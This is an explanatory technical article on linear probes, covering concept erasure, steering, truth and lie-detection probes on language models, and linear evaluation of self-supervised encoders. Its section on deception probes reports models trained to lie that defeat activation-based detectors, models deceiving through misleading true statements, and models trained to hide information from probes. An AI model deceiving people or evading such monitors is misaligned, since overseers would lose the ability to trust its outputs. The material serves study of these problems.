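| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
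|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not make the network's output worse. This result, the clearest in the table, shows that a property can be easy to read from a layer even when the output doesn't depend on it.

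Elazar and colleagues also concluded that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance, and reported a p-value of 0.871. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word accuracy is only about 0.09 in magnitude. But some of a probe's accuracy can come from common labels. The named-entity probe's 93.5% is only seven points better than always guessing the most common label. If we subtract each property's own baseline of this kind from its probe's accuracy, the rank correlation rises to 0.77. Six properties are too few to settle whether accuracy and importance are correlated.

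A second control tests whether INLP removed too much. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the model as 32 extra numbers per word and retrained the final layer. Word accuracy recovered to between 92.7% and 97.3% for every property except grammatical relation, where it reached 73.8%. They attribute the shortfall partly to the number of directions removed. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions may leave as few as 30.

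In a second set of experiments, they hid each word, so BERT had to guess it from its context, as in its original training. Removing part-of-speech information mainly hurt predictions of grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In the sentences they inspected, the model replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

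Elazar and colleagues argue that amnesic probing is pointless if a probe scores at chance, because the model then can't use the information. XOR is a counterexample for linear probes, since a linear probe can't read the XOR of two bits from the raw bits, but later layers can compute it. The argument is safer at the last layer, where little computation remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy, so those layers had evidently rebuilt most of it. *LEACE* therefore proposes concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer in turn.

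### How removal takes out a correlated feature

The harder problem is that the probe's direction may contain more than the property. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. The first is +1 if a sentence contains a negation and −1 otherwise. The second is +1 if the sentence contradicts the one before it and −1 otherwise. The two numbers agree in 80% of sentences. The network outputs only the second number, so it never uses negation.

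The mean activation is (1, 0.6) for sentences with a negation and (−1, −0.6) for those without. The difference between the two means points along (1, 0.6) rather than (1, 0) because sentences with a negation are more often contradictions. The last three columns of the table show the network's output after different removals.

| Negation, contradiction | Share of sentences | Original output | Projecting out (1, 0.6) | LEACE | Projecting out (1, 0) |
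|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 40% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.4 | 1 |
| −1, +1 | 10% | 1 | 1.18 | 1.6 | 1 |
| +1, −1 | 10% | −1 | −1.18 | −1.6 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 40% | −1 | −0.29 | −0.4 | −1 |

Projecting out the mean difference shrinks the output by 71% for the most common sentences and makes the output depend on negation, even though it didn't before. LEACE has the same flaw, because making the means equal for sentences with and without negation requires removing whatever correlates with negation. With random noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to each of the two numbers, either removal lowers the network's accuracy at classifying contradictions from 98% to 80%. A researcher who saw this drop would wrongly conclude that the network relies on negation.

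Neither of the amnesic controls would reveal the mistake. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction would hardly overlap with the second number, so removing that direction would do almost no damage. In the gold-label control, performance would recover as soon as the final layer got the negation label back, because in the noise-free example, adding 0.6 times the negation value to the LEACE output restores 1 and −1 exactly.

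Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the probed property's own features separate the classes perfectly. They consider a classifier that maximises the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest points. If the correlated feature also separates those points, giving it some weight widens the margin, so the classifier uses it.

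They then tested INLP on classifiers that should not use the concept, because their training examples all had the same value of it. In one test, the task was to detect contradictions in MultiNLI and the concept was the presence of words such as "never" and "nobody". INLP should have changed nothing, but it eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every nonzero correlation between task and concept that they tried. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60% wherever task and concept were correlated.

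Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy drops doesn't solve the problem. In an artificial text task where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, the classifier depended on the concept more at that point than at the start. Changing the concept in the text shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing will wrongly indicate that a model uses a concept, and they recommend checking any removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept.

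### More precise removal, and what it cannot fix

Part of the damage comes from removing too many directions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment for three properties and compared INLP with mean projection and LEACE, which remove only one direction per class. Mean projection removes the difference between each class's mean and the mean of the rest. After any of the three methods, probes for the property scored at most about four points above always guessing the most common label. The table shows word accuracy in percent, with the score after removing equally many random directions in brackets. The intact model scored 94.1%.

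| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

INLP fails the control on the first two properties, where removing random directions did more harm. That comparison was hardly informative, because INLP had used 779 directions for grammatical relations, and removing 779 random directions from a vector of 768 numbers leaves nothing.

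With LEACE, removing grammatical relations lowers performance by 7 points instead of 85, so nearly all of the original effect came from unintended damage to the representation. The ranking also changes, with grammatical relations mattering most under INLP and fine part of speech under the other two methods. These results favour the newer methods, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues rely on the same two controls, which can't detect the loss of a correlated feature.

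*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves that no choice of map can avoid this problem. If a concept and a task label are correlated and an eraser hides the concept from every linear classifier, then either the activations lose all linear information about the task, or the concept stays readable among examples with the same task label. In the example above, LEACE gives contradictions an output of 0.4 if they contain a negation and 1.6 if they don't, so negation is perfectly readable among contradictions. The output can't depend on the contradiction label alone, because sentences with a negation are more often contradictions, so their average output would be higher and a linear classifier could detect the negation.

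Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, equalises the means separately within each task label. In the example, this removes only the direction (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, which is the correct result for this network. He and colleagues designed the method to let hospitals share image representations without revealing unrelated facts about patients. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE. Using the method to test what a network uses requires examples labelled for both the task and the concept. That is feasible when the task has two answers but much harder when the network is choosing among thousands of possible next words.

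### Adding a direction instead

The complementary test adds a direction v to the activations, h′ = h + αv, and checks whether the output shifts towards the property as α grows. Nanda and colleagues' Othello interventions worked this way. In an earlier experiment that Belinkov describes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used the gradients of a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations. General word prediction hardly changed, but the model did better on sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can find features a model uses, while Elazar and colleagues concluded that probes don't always do so. Both conclusions can be right, since the two studies tested different properties in different models.

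The weights of a probe are an obvious choice for v, but a direction that classifies well can be a poor one to add. Suppose a property c is 0 or 1, and n is some unrelated quantity with a standard deviation of 2. The layer outputs

h1 = c + n

h2 = n

The probe h1 − h2, with weights (1, −1), recovers c exactly. The weight on h2 serves only to cancel n. When the property c changes from 0 to 1, the activations move by (1, 0).

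Suppose the next layer uses h1 − h2 for the property and h2 for something else. Adding (1, −1) changes h1 − h2 by 2 but also disturbs h2, whereas adding (1, 0) changes h1 − h2 by 1 and leaves h2 alone. But (1, 0) is a poor classifier, because it reads c + n and is right only about 60% of the time. In general, the best direction for classifying is Σ⁻¹δ and the average change in the activations is δ. LEACE uses the same two vectors.

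This is one reason to steer with the difference between class means. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example, the refusal vector. This is the mean activation over prompts that a language model refuses minus the mean over prompts that it answers, and changing the activations along it strongly affects how often the model refuses. But if the property correlates with something else in the data, the mean difference includes that too, just as (1, 0.6) included contradiction as well as negation.

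Adding a vector can also push the activations to values that no real input produces, especially if α is large. Activation patching reduces this risk by inserting only values that the network has produced. The researcher records the activation's component along the probe's direction for an input that has the property, then substitutes it for the same component while the network processes an input without the property. If the output shifts towards the property, the network uses information along that direction. The result depends on the layer and token chosen for the patch.

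Barez and colleagues list three recent benchmarks, RAVEL, MIB and AxBench, that evaluate directions by intervening on them and measuring the effects. The methods compared include mean differences and directions found without labels. They warn that steering can be brittle, since a direction found in one model or on one kind of text may not work on another. Adding a direction may also change several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

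The result is also hard to interpret when removing a property leaves the output unchanged, because the network may also encode that property elsewhere or reach the same answer in another way.

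## Probes on language models, and scores that fail on new data

Suppose a linear probe trained on a language model's activations tells true statements from false ones with 95% accuracy on held-out examples. The probe may have found how the model represents truth, or only something that correlates with truth in the dataset. The test score would be the same in either case.

### How a random split hides a second cue

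One dataset in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) mixes human writing with text from ChatGPT, and the probe predicts which is which from the last token's activations. The ChatGPT texts more often end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A single feature that responds mainly to punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary logistic regression probe for this task over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

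A random split can't reveal that a probe relies on a cue that happens to match the label, because the training and test sets get the same mixture of examples. If the cue matches the label in 90% of the training examples, it also matches it in about 90% of the test examples, so a probe that uses only the cue scores about 90%. On new data with two equally common classes, where the cue is unrelated to the label, the same probe scores about 50%. Keeping each document on one side of the split doesn't help if the same cue appears across all the documents.

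A probe trained to detect false statements may instead learn a cue that happens to accompany them in its training data. The cue can be a topic, if most of the false statements are about chemistry, or length, if the lies are longer than the honest answers. It can also be a word such as "not", or the position of the lie in a conversation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the problem to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and may therefore call a cow on sand a camel.

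### Truth probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, guarded against the topic cue. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics and made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a small network with three hidden layers, so it wasn't a linear probe. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for the language model OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA 2 7B. The same classifier scored 54% on BERT's vectors, which suggests that the wording alone held little information about whether a statement was true.

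Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these classifiers on the larger LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows accuracy in percent at three late layers. For the last column, they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data.

| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with the larger training set |
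|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

About half of the negated statements are true, so 37% accuracy is worse than guessing. The classifiers had learned a systematic pattern that tended to give the wrong answer when a statement contained "not".

*Truth is Universal* (2024) explains this failure with two directions in the activations. Along one, true and false statements separate the same way whether or not they contain "not". Along the other, the separation reverses for negated statements. A simplified calculation shows what this does to a probe. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out noise, suppose the activations along the two directions are

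h1 = a·t

h2 = b·p·t

In affirmative statements, p is always 1, so both numbers predict truth perfectly and the training data gives no reason to prefer either. The difference of class means is (2a, 2b). Up to a factor of 2, the probe's score is

a·h1 + b·h2 = (a² + p·b²)·t.

For affirmative statements the score is (a² + b²)·t, which always has the right sign. For negated statements it is (a² − b²)·t, so the probe classifies them all correctly if a is larger than b and all incorrectly if b is larger. If half of the training statements are negated, h2 averages to zero within each class and the difference of means becomes (2a, 0), which classifies both kinds of statement correctly. *Truth is Universal* reports that, in practice, adding negated statements to the training set let the direction generalise to other negated statements and better separate true from false in statements joined by "and"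 or "or".

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi measured both directions in Llama 3.1 8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). At layer 7, the direction that reverses accounted for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. If these shares stand in for b² and a², a probe trained on affirmative statements should label negated ones backwards at layer 7, do no better than chance around layer 12, and label them correctly in later layers.

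Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. But on negated versions, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, which means they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. Probes in the middle layers generalised well. A researcher who checked only accuracy on affirmative statements would have had no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 6.

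The choice of layer doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used late layers, where the general direction should dominate. They also used an older model, non-linear classifiers and more varied statements, any of which could matter. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesises that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe, and tests this on models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B. It counts a probe as generalising if its AUROC exceeds 0.5, which is a low bar, since a probe that scores 0.6 would be of little use. According to Poulis and colleagues, the study found strong generalisation to simple logical changes such as negation and weaker generalisation to question-answering benchmarks.

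### Truth, or something that usually goes with it

Researchers can remove negation as a cue, but other cues, such as how probable the text is, are harder to separate from truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that the probability LLaMA 2 70B gives to statements like "The Spanish word 'nariz' means 'nose'" correlates with their truth at 0.95. The correlation is −0.89 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is still France.

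To test this explanation, they trained probes on text that states no facts and ends in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one. These probes were accurate on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Probes trained on truth labels did much better. On the two larger LLaMA 2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") scored above 95% on the Spanish translations. Topic or wording can hardly explain this result, because numbers and Spanish vocabulary have so little in common.

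Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Levinstein and Herrmann list many other properties that a probe might detect instead of truth, including "true and socially acceptable to assert" and "believed by most Westerners". They argue that researchers can never rule out all of these, because they can train a probe only on statements that they can label with confidence. Truth and common belief tend to agree on those statements.

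Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. It trains a probe on pairs made of a statement and its negation. The probe's two outputs must add up to 1, and one of them must be close to 0. A probe that detects truth meets both conditions, but so does one that detects the word "not". At the last layer, their probe's average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy on truth was 55%.

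Even an intervention may not settle which concept a probe has found. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to the activations of LLaMA 2 13B to make it label false Spanish translations as true. A score of 0 meant no change, and 1 meant the model became as confident as it is about true translations. The difference of class means from the city statements scored 0.77, and the same kind of direction from the text that states no facts scored 0.70. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the second result may come from the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability in the translations.

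### Other tasks and longer conversations

Truth probes also fail when the model has to compute the answer. Poulis and colleagues compared statements that require recalling facts with arithmetic, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", and counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" with a list of five cities. Probes could separate true from false recall statements in early to middle layers, but could do so for arithmetic and longer lists only in much later layers. They generalised markedly worse when statements took a few more steps to check. Telling the model to judge whether the statement was correct changed the probe's direction and could improve generalisation to recall tasks. These results are a reason to treat a truth direction as specific to its layer, kind of task and prompt unless tests show that it generalises.

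A probe's performance can also depend on where a lie appears in the text. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes trained on single statements generalised quite well to short conversations that end with a lie, but very poorly to longer conversations in which the lie came earlier. Probes usually read the model's representation at the last token, which may contribute to this, since by then the model has read other text that may be true.

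### From false statements to lies

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, so a deception probe needs labels that account for the model's knowledge. Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest model replies, includes a setting in which the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. This definition excludes honest mistakes, but a probe could score well by detecting the instruction to deceive, which precedes every lie.

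For that reason, researchers test such probes on other kinds of lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses four test sets. In one, a model has to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, models that have learned the user's gender deny knowing it. In a third, a model under pressure from a harmful request picks an answer that contradicts the one it previously gave as correct.

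*Did you lie?* (2026) compares four lie detectors, including two activation probes, one of them from the safety organisation Apollo Research. When a prompt had asked for the lies, the detectors worked better on more capable models. On 13 models whose training had made them lie, the performance of every detector based on activations or output probabilities dropped sharply. The study concludes that existing detectors can't support high-confidence claims about when a model is lying, though they may be useful alongside other tools.

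Role-play is another hard case. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 replies from three models playing characters who deny plain facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed, particularly when they had to distinguish correct from incorrect answers given under the same character prompt. That comparison is informative because a probe could separate a conspiracy theorist's false answers from an ordinary assistant's true ones just by detecting the character.

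Published AUROC figures for deception probes exceed 0.96 on clean benchmarks, but the scores fall badly when the data changes. Sachin Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, concludes that narrow training data caused these failures, so they may not be permanent. Kumar tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. After training on text in varied styles, the probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen. This is good evidence about changes in style, but a new style is a smaller change than a new reason for lying, so it doesn't contradict the results on models trained to lie.

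Truth probes can also miss deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, which a probe for falsehood would miss. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) shows that developers can also train a model to hide information from a probe.

### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

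If a probe fails because it mixes the concept with other cues, cleaner inputs might help. A sparse autoencoder is a network with a very wide hidden layer that learns to reproduce a language model's activations while keeping most of its hidden units at zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each of these units, called latents, corresponds to one recognisable concept, so that a probe could read only the few relevant latents.

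Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding probes on sparse autoencoder latents improves on methods that use only raw activations. They used 113 two-class datasets and activations from Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For the autoencoder probes, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the classes. They compared these probes with five methods on the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression and small neural networks. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test score, once with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without.

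An autoencoder probe did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. They also gave no meaningful improvement with few training examples, unbalanced classes or mislabelled examples. On eight datasets with shifted test data, such as translated text, ordinary logistic regression often generalised better. For example, the latent that best matched the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A latent with a sensible description can therefore respond to something narrower than the concept described.

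The autoencoder probes did better against a weaker baseline, winning almost 20% of comparisons when they could use every token and the raw-activation probes could use only the last one. They won less than 9% once the raw-activation probes could use every token too. Kantamneni and colleagues don't treat their results as evidence against sparse autoencoders in general. For example, they found the punctuation problem by looking at latents, although ordinary probes could have led them to it.

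### Checking a probe before relying on it

The researcher with the 95% probe should first test it on held-out datasets built differently from the training data, ideally ones where a suspected cue is absent or reversed. Reporting each dataset separately is better than averaging them, because an AUROC of 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones averages to 0.5, which looks like chance performance rather than a reversed cue. The best layer may also differ between datasets. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for OPT-6.7b worked best at layer 20 on the held-out topics but at layer 28 on sentences the model had written.

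Paired examples let researchers test one cue at a time. The two examples in a pair should differ only in the concept, such as a true and a false translation of the same Spanish word, and both should go in the training set or both in the test set. Adding the negation of every statement balances the word "not" across the two classes. For a probe that detects lies, each pair is a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question under the same prompt. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes trained on statements together with their opposites generalised better than probes trained on the statements alone.

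A text-only baseline measures how well the labels can be predicted from the words alone. It is a classifier fitted to the text's length, last token and word counts, or to the vectors of a much weaker model. If the baseline also scores 95%, the probe's score is weak evidence about the language model. A baseline near 50% is reassuring but not conclusive. BERT's 54% on Azaria and Mitchell's data did not reveal the negation problem, because a cue such as the association between Paris and France takes knowledge that a weak model may lack. High selectivity doesn't rule out such a cue either.

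The last check is on the threshold, the score above which a probe labels an input positive, because a threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another. On 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b, Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers labeled about 70% true, although only 48.6% were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, which for layer 28 averaged 0.88 instead of 0.5. Accuracy on the remaining sentences was 71%, compared with 64% on the full set at the old threshold.

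The threshold also has to suit the base rate, which is how common the concept is where the probe will run. Most test sets are about half positive, whereas lies in ordinary use may be rare. Suppose a deception probe has an AUROC of 0.96, and its scores for honest and dishonest replies follow two bell curves of equal width. If the threshold lets through 1% of honest replies as false alarms, the probe catches 56% of the lies. This share is the probe's recall at a 1% false-positive rate. If a share π of all replies are lies, the share of alarms that are correct is

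π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · false-positive rate).

The base rate of 1 in 1,000 in the table is an assumption, chosen for illustration.

| Setting | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set: 500 lies, 500 honest replies, 1% false-positive rate | 280 | 5 | 98% |
| In use: 1,000 lies, 999,000 honest replies, 1% false-positive rate | 560 | 9,990 | 5% |
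| In use, with a 0.1% false-positive rate | 270 | 999 | 21% |

The first two rows have the same probe and threshold, but in use about 19 of every 20 alarms are false. Raising the threshold makes each alarm more likely to be correct, but the probe then misses nearly three quarters of the lies. Accuracy would not reveal these problems, because a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time in use.

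A small test set isn't enough to measure a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%. With 500 honest replies, the expected number of false alarms is 0.5, so most test sets of that size would contain none. Researchers need tens of thousands of honest replies to estimate the rate well, and those replies should come from the setting where the probe will run.

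## How linear probing became the standard test of self-supervised learning

Linear probes measure what a single network represents. Researchers also use them to compare ways of training an encoder without labels, a practice called linear evaluation. It became standard for image encoders between 2016 and 2020.

### Why the pretraining task is a poor guide

Performance on pretraining tasks is a poor way to compare self-supervised networks. Different methods use different tasks, and errors in guessing the colours of a grey photograph can't be measured on the same scale as errors in guessing how far a photograph has been rotated. Even when two networks train on the same task, the one that does it better may have worse features.

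In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) measured both contrastive accuracy and linear evaluation accuracy. Their method, SimCLR, trains an image network to recognise which altered copies of photographs come from the same original. Contrastive accuracy is how often the network picks the right copy, here from about 4,096 candidates. The researchers varied whether the loss rescales vectors to equal length before comparing them, and the temperature, a number that divides the similarity scores. For each combination, they also ran a linear evaluation on ImageNet and recorded top-1 accuracy, the share of test images whose highest-scored class is correct.

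| Equal length | Temperature | Contrastive accuracy (%) | Linear evaluation, top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 100 | 92.1 | 57.0 |
| No | 10 | 91.7 | 57.2 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 90.5 | 59.7 |
| Yes | 0.1 | 87.8 | 64.4 |
| Yes | 0.5 | 68.2 | 60.7 |
| Yes | 1 | 59.1 | 58.0 |

The two networks that were best at the pretraining task had the worst features, and the rank correlation between the last two columns is −0.6. Six settings of one method are too few to show that success at the task generally hurts the features. But a researcher who selected by contrastive accuracy would have chosen a setting 7.4 points below the best one.

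A network can often solve its pretraining task with a shortcut. Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues showed that colour histograms are enough to tell photographs apart. When they altered copies of a photograph in only one way, such as by cropping, the network could match the copies almost perfectly but learned poor features.

The speech experiments with contrastive predictive coding (CPC) had a similar problem. The network predicts its own features of the upcoming sound in steps of 10 milliseconds, and the task gets harder the further ahead it predicts. When van den Oord and colleagues had it predict only two steps ahead, a linear probe for phones reached 28.5% accuracy, barely better than the 27.6% for an untrained network. Predicting 12 steps ahead raised the accuracy to 64.6%. On text, they found that models that learned more about their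 pretraining books weren't always better at other tasks.

When Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues enlarged CPC in *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2020), they found that batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations using averages over the whole batch of training examples, made the features of large models worse. They suspect that it leaks information between the parts of an image, giving the network another shortcut to the right answer without learning anything about the content. They write that unsupervised metrics "tell us little about downstream performance", and they chose their design by linear evaluation instead.

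### Testing a network that learned to colour photographs

Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Colorful Image Colorization*, trained a network to predict the colours of a photograph from its lightness alone. Any colour photograph can serve as a training example, because it contains the right answer. Many objects, such as apples, have several plausible colours, and a network that minimises squared error will predict a dull average of them. To avoid this, they divided the possible colours into 313 bins and trained the network to give a probability to each bin, with extra weight on rare colours.

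People judging pairs of photographs mistook the network's colours for the real ones in 32% of trials. To test whether the network had also learned anything about objects, Zhang and colleagues retrained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on the colouring task, using ImageNet photographs without their labels. They froze its weights and trained a linear classifier on the output of each convolutional layer to predict the ImageNet classes. To keep the classifiers small, they averaged neighbouring positions until each layer had fewer than 10,000 features.

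The upper reference point was AlexNet trained on the ImageNet labels, and the lower one was the same architecture with random weights, whose accuracy peaked in the middle layers. The colouring network's first layer did worse than those of some rival self-supervised networks, but from the second layer on the network was competitive, even though it saw only grey images. Removing colour lowered the accuracy of the supervised and random networks by about 6 points at every layer.

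Alain and Bengio published their probes in the same year, though neither paper cites the other. They probed networks trained with labels to understand what each layer contributed. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether training without labels could produce the same kind of features, and they compared methods as well as layers.

### Contrastive predictive coding

Contrastive predictive coding is the 2018 method whose phone results appeared earlier in connection with nonlinear probes. Van den Oord and colleagues wanted a network to keep what the different parts of a signal have in common, such as the phone being spoken or the object in a picture, and to discard local noise. They argue that predicting the raw signal wastes capacity, because an image may contain thousands of bits of information while its class, out of 1,024, is only 10 bits. Their network therefore predicts its own features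 of the signal, in three steps:

1. An encoder turns each piece x_t of the signal into a vector z_t.
2. A context network reads z_1 to z_t in order and summarises them in a vector c_t.
3. For each number of steps k, a learned matrix W_k turns c_t into a prediction of z_(t+k).

The score of a candidate x_j as the piece k steps ahead compares this prediction with the candidate's own vector z_j:

f_k(x_j, c_t) = exp(z_j · W_k c_t)

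The loss, called InfoNCE, uses a set of N candidates. One is the true continuation x_(t+k), and the other N − 1, the negatives, come from elsewhere in the data. The loss is the average over the training examples of

−log [ f_k(x_(t+k), c_t) / Σ_j f_k(x_j, c_t) ]

with the sum running over all N candidates. This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier, with candidates instead of classes. Without negatives, the network could make every prediction correct by giving every piece the same vector.

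The best possible score has a simple form. If candidate i is the true continuation, it comes from the distribution p(x|c) and the others come from p(x). The probability of this is proportional to p(x_i|c) times the product of p(x_l) over the other candidates. Dividing by the product of p(x_l) over all candidates, which doesn't depend on i, leaves p(x_i|c) / p(x_i). A perfect scorer would therefore measure how much more likely a candidate is in this context than in general. The average logarithm of this ratio for true continuations is the mutual information between the context and the continuation, and van den Oord and colleagues derive the bound

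I(x_(t+k); c_t) ≥ log N − loss.

With 64 candidates, a network that gives them all the same score has a loss of 6 bits, so the bound is 0. If training lowers the loss to 2 bits, the context contains at least 4 bits of information about the continuation. The bound cannot exceed 6 bits, which is one reason to use many candidates.

Chen and colleagues note that it is unclear whether such methods work because they maximise mutual information or because of the specific form of the loss. Mutual information also differs from usable information, as discussed earlier, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier can read a phone or an object class from the features. Van den Oord and colleagues had to test this separately.

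For speech, they fitted linear classifiers to c_t because a single z_t may cover too little sound to identify a phone. Besides the phone probe described earlier, they fitted one to predict which of the 251 people was speaking. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Features | Phone | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 27.6 | 1.87 |
| MFCC (hand-designed audio features) | 39.7 | 17.6 |
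| CPC | 64.6 | 97.4 |
| Same architecture trained on the labels | 74.6 | 98.5 |

The same 256 numbers therefore contain information about both what someone is saying and who is saying it. The CPC features come within about a point of the supervised network at identifying speakers. They trail it by 10 points at identifying phones, though a probe with a hidden layer closed most of that gap.

Speaker identity can also be a shortcut. The linear probe's phone accuracy fell to 57.3% when the negatives came from various speakers but never from the current recording. It was 64.6% when they came from the same speaker, also excluding the current recording. A plausible explanation is that the network can often reject a negative in a different voice without using information about the phones.

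For images, the researchers cut each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of overlapping patches. The encoder turned each patch into 1,024 numbers, and the context network read the rows from top to bottom and predicted up to five rows below. The researchers then averaged the patches' features and fitted a linear classifier to the 1,024 averages. On ImageNet, the classifier reached 48.7% top-1 accuracy and 73.6% top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the five with the highest scores.

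The best previous top-1 score on a similar network was 39.6%, from a colouring network in a study by Doersch and Zisserman. Colouring had scored 35.2% on AlexNet, so changing the architecture alone added about four points. According to van den Oord and colleagues, Doersch and Zisserman kept a 3 × 3 grid of features instead of averaging them. That gave their classifier 9,216 inputs, nine times as many as CPC's, so a larger probe can't explain CPC's lead.

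### A larger network and a better recipe

Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose quickly in 2019 and 2020, partly because researchers used bigger networks. Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer reached 55.4% in 2019 with a network of 86 million parameters trained to predict the angle by which an image had been rotated. Bachman, Hjelm and Buchwalter reached 68.1% the same year with AMDIM, a contrastive method that makes predictions between layers of the network as well as between places in the image. Their network had 626 million parameters.

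Hénaff and colleagues raised CPC's score from 48.7% to 71.5%. They made the encoder deeper and wider, enlarged the patches, predicted each patch from all four directions, distorted the patches more strongly, and added layer normalisation, which rescales activations without mixing examples. Each change added 2 to 5 points. They measured these gains on their own validation set, separate from the official one, so that repeated testing would not inflate the final score.

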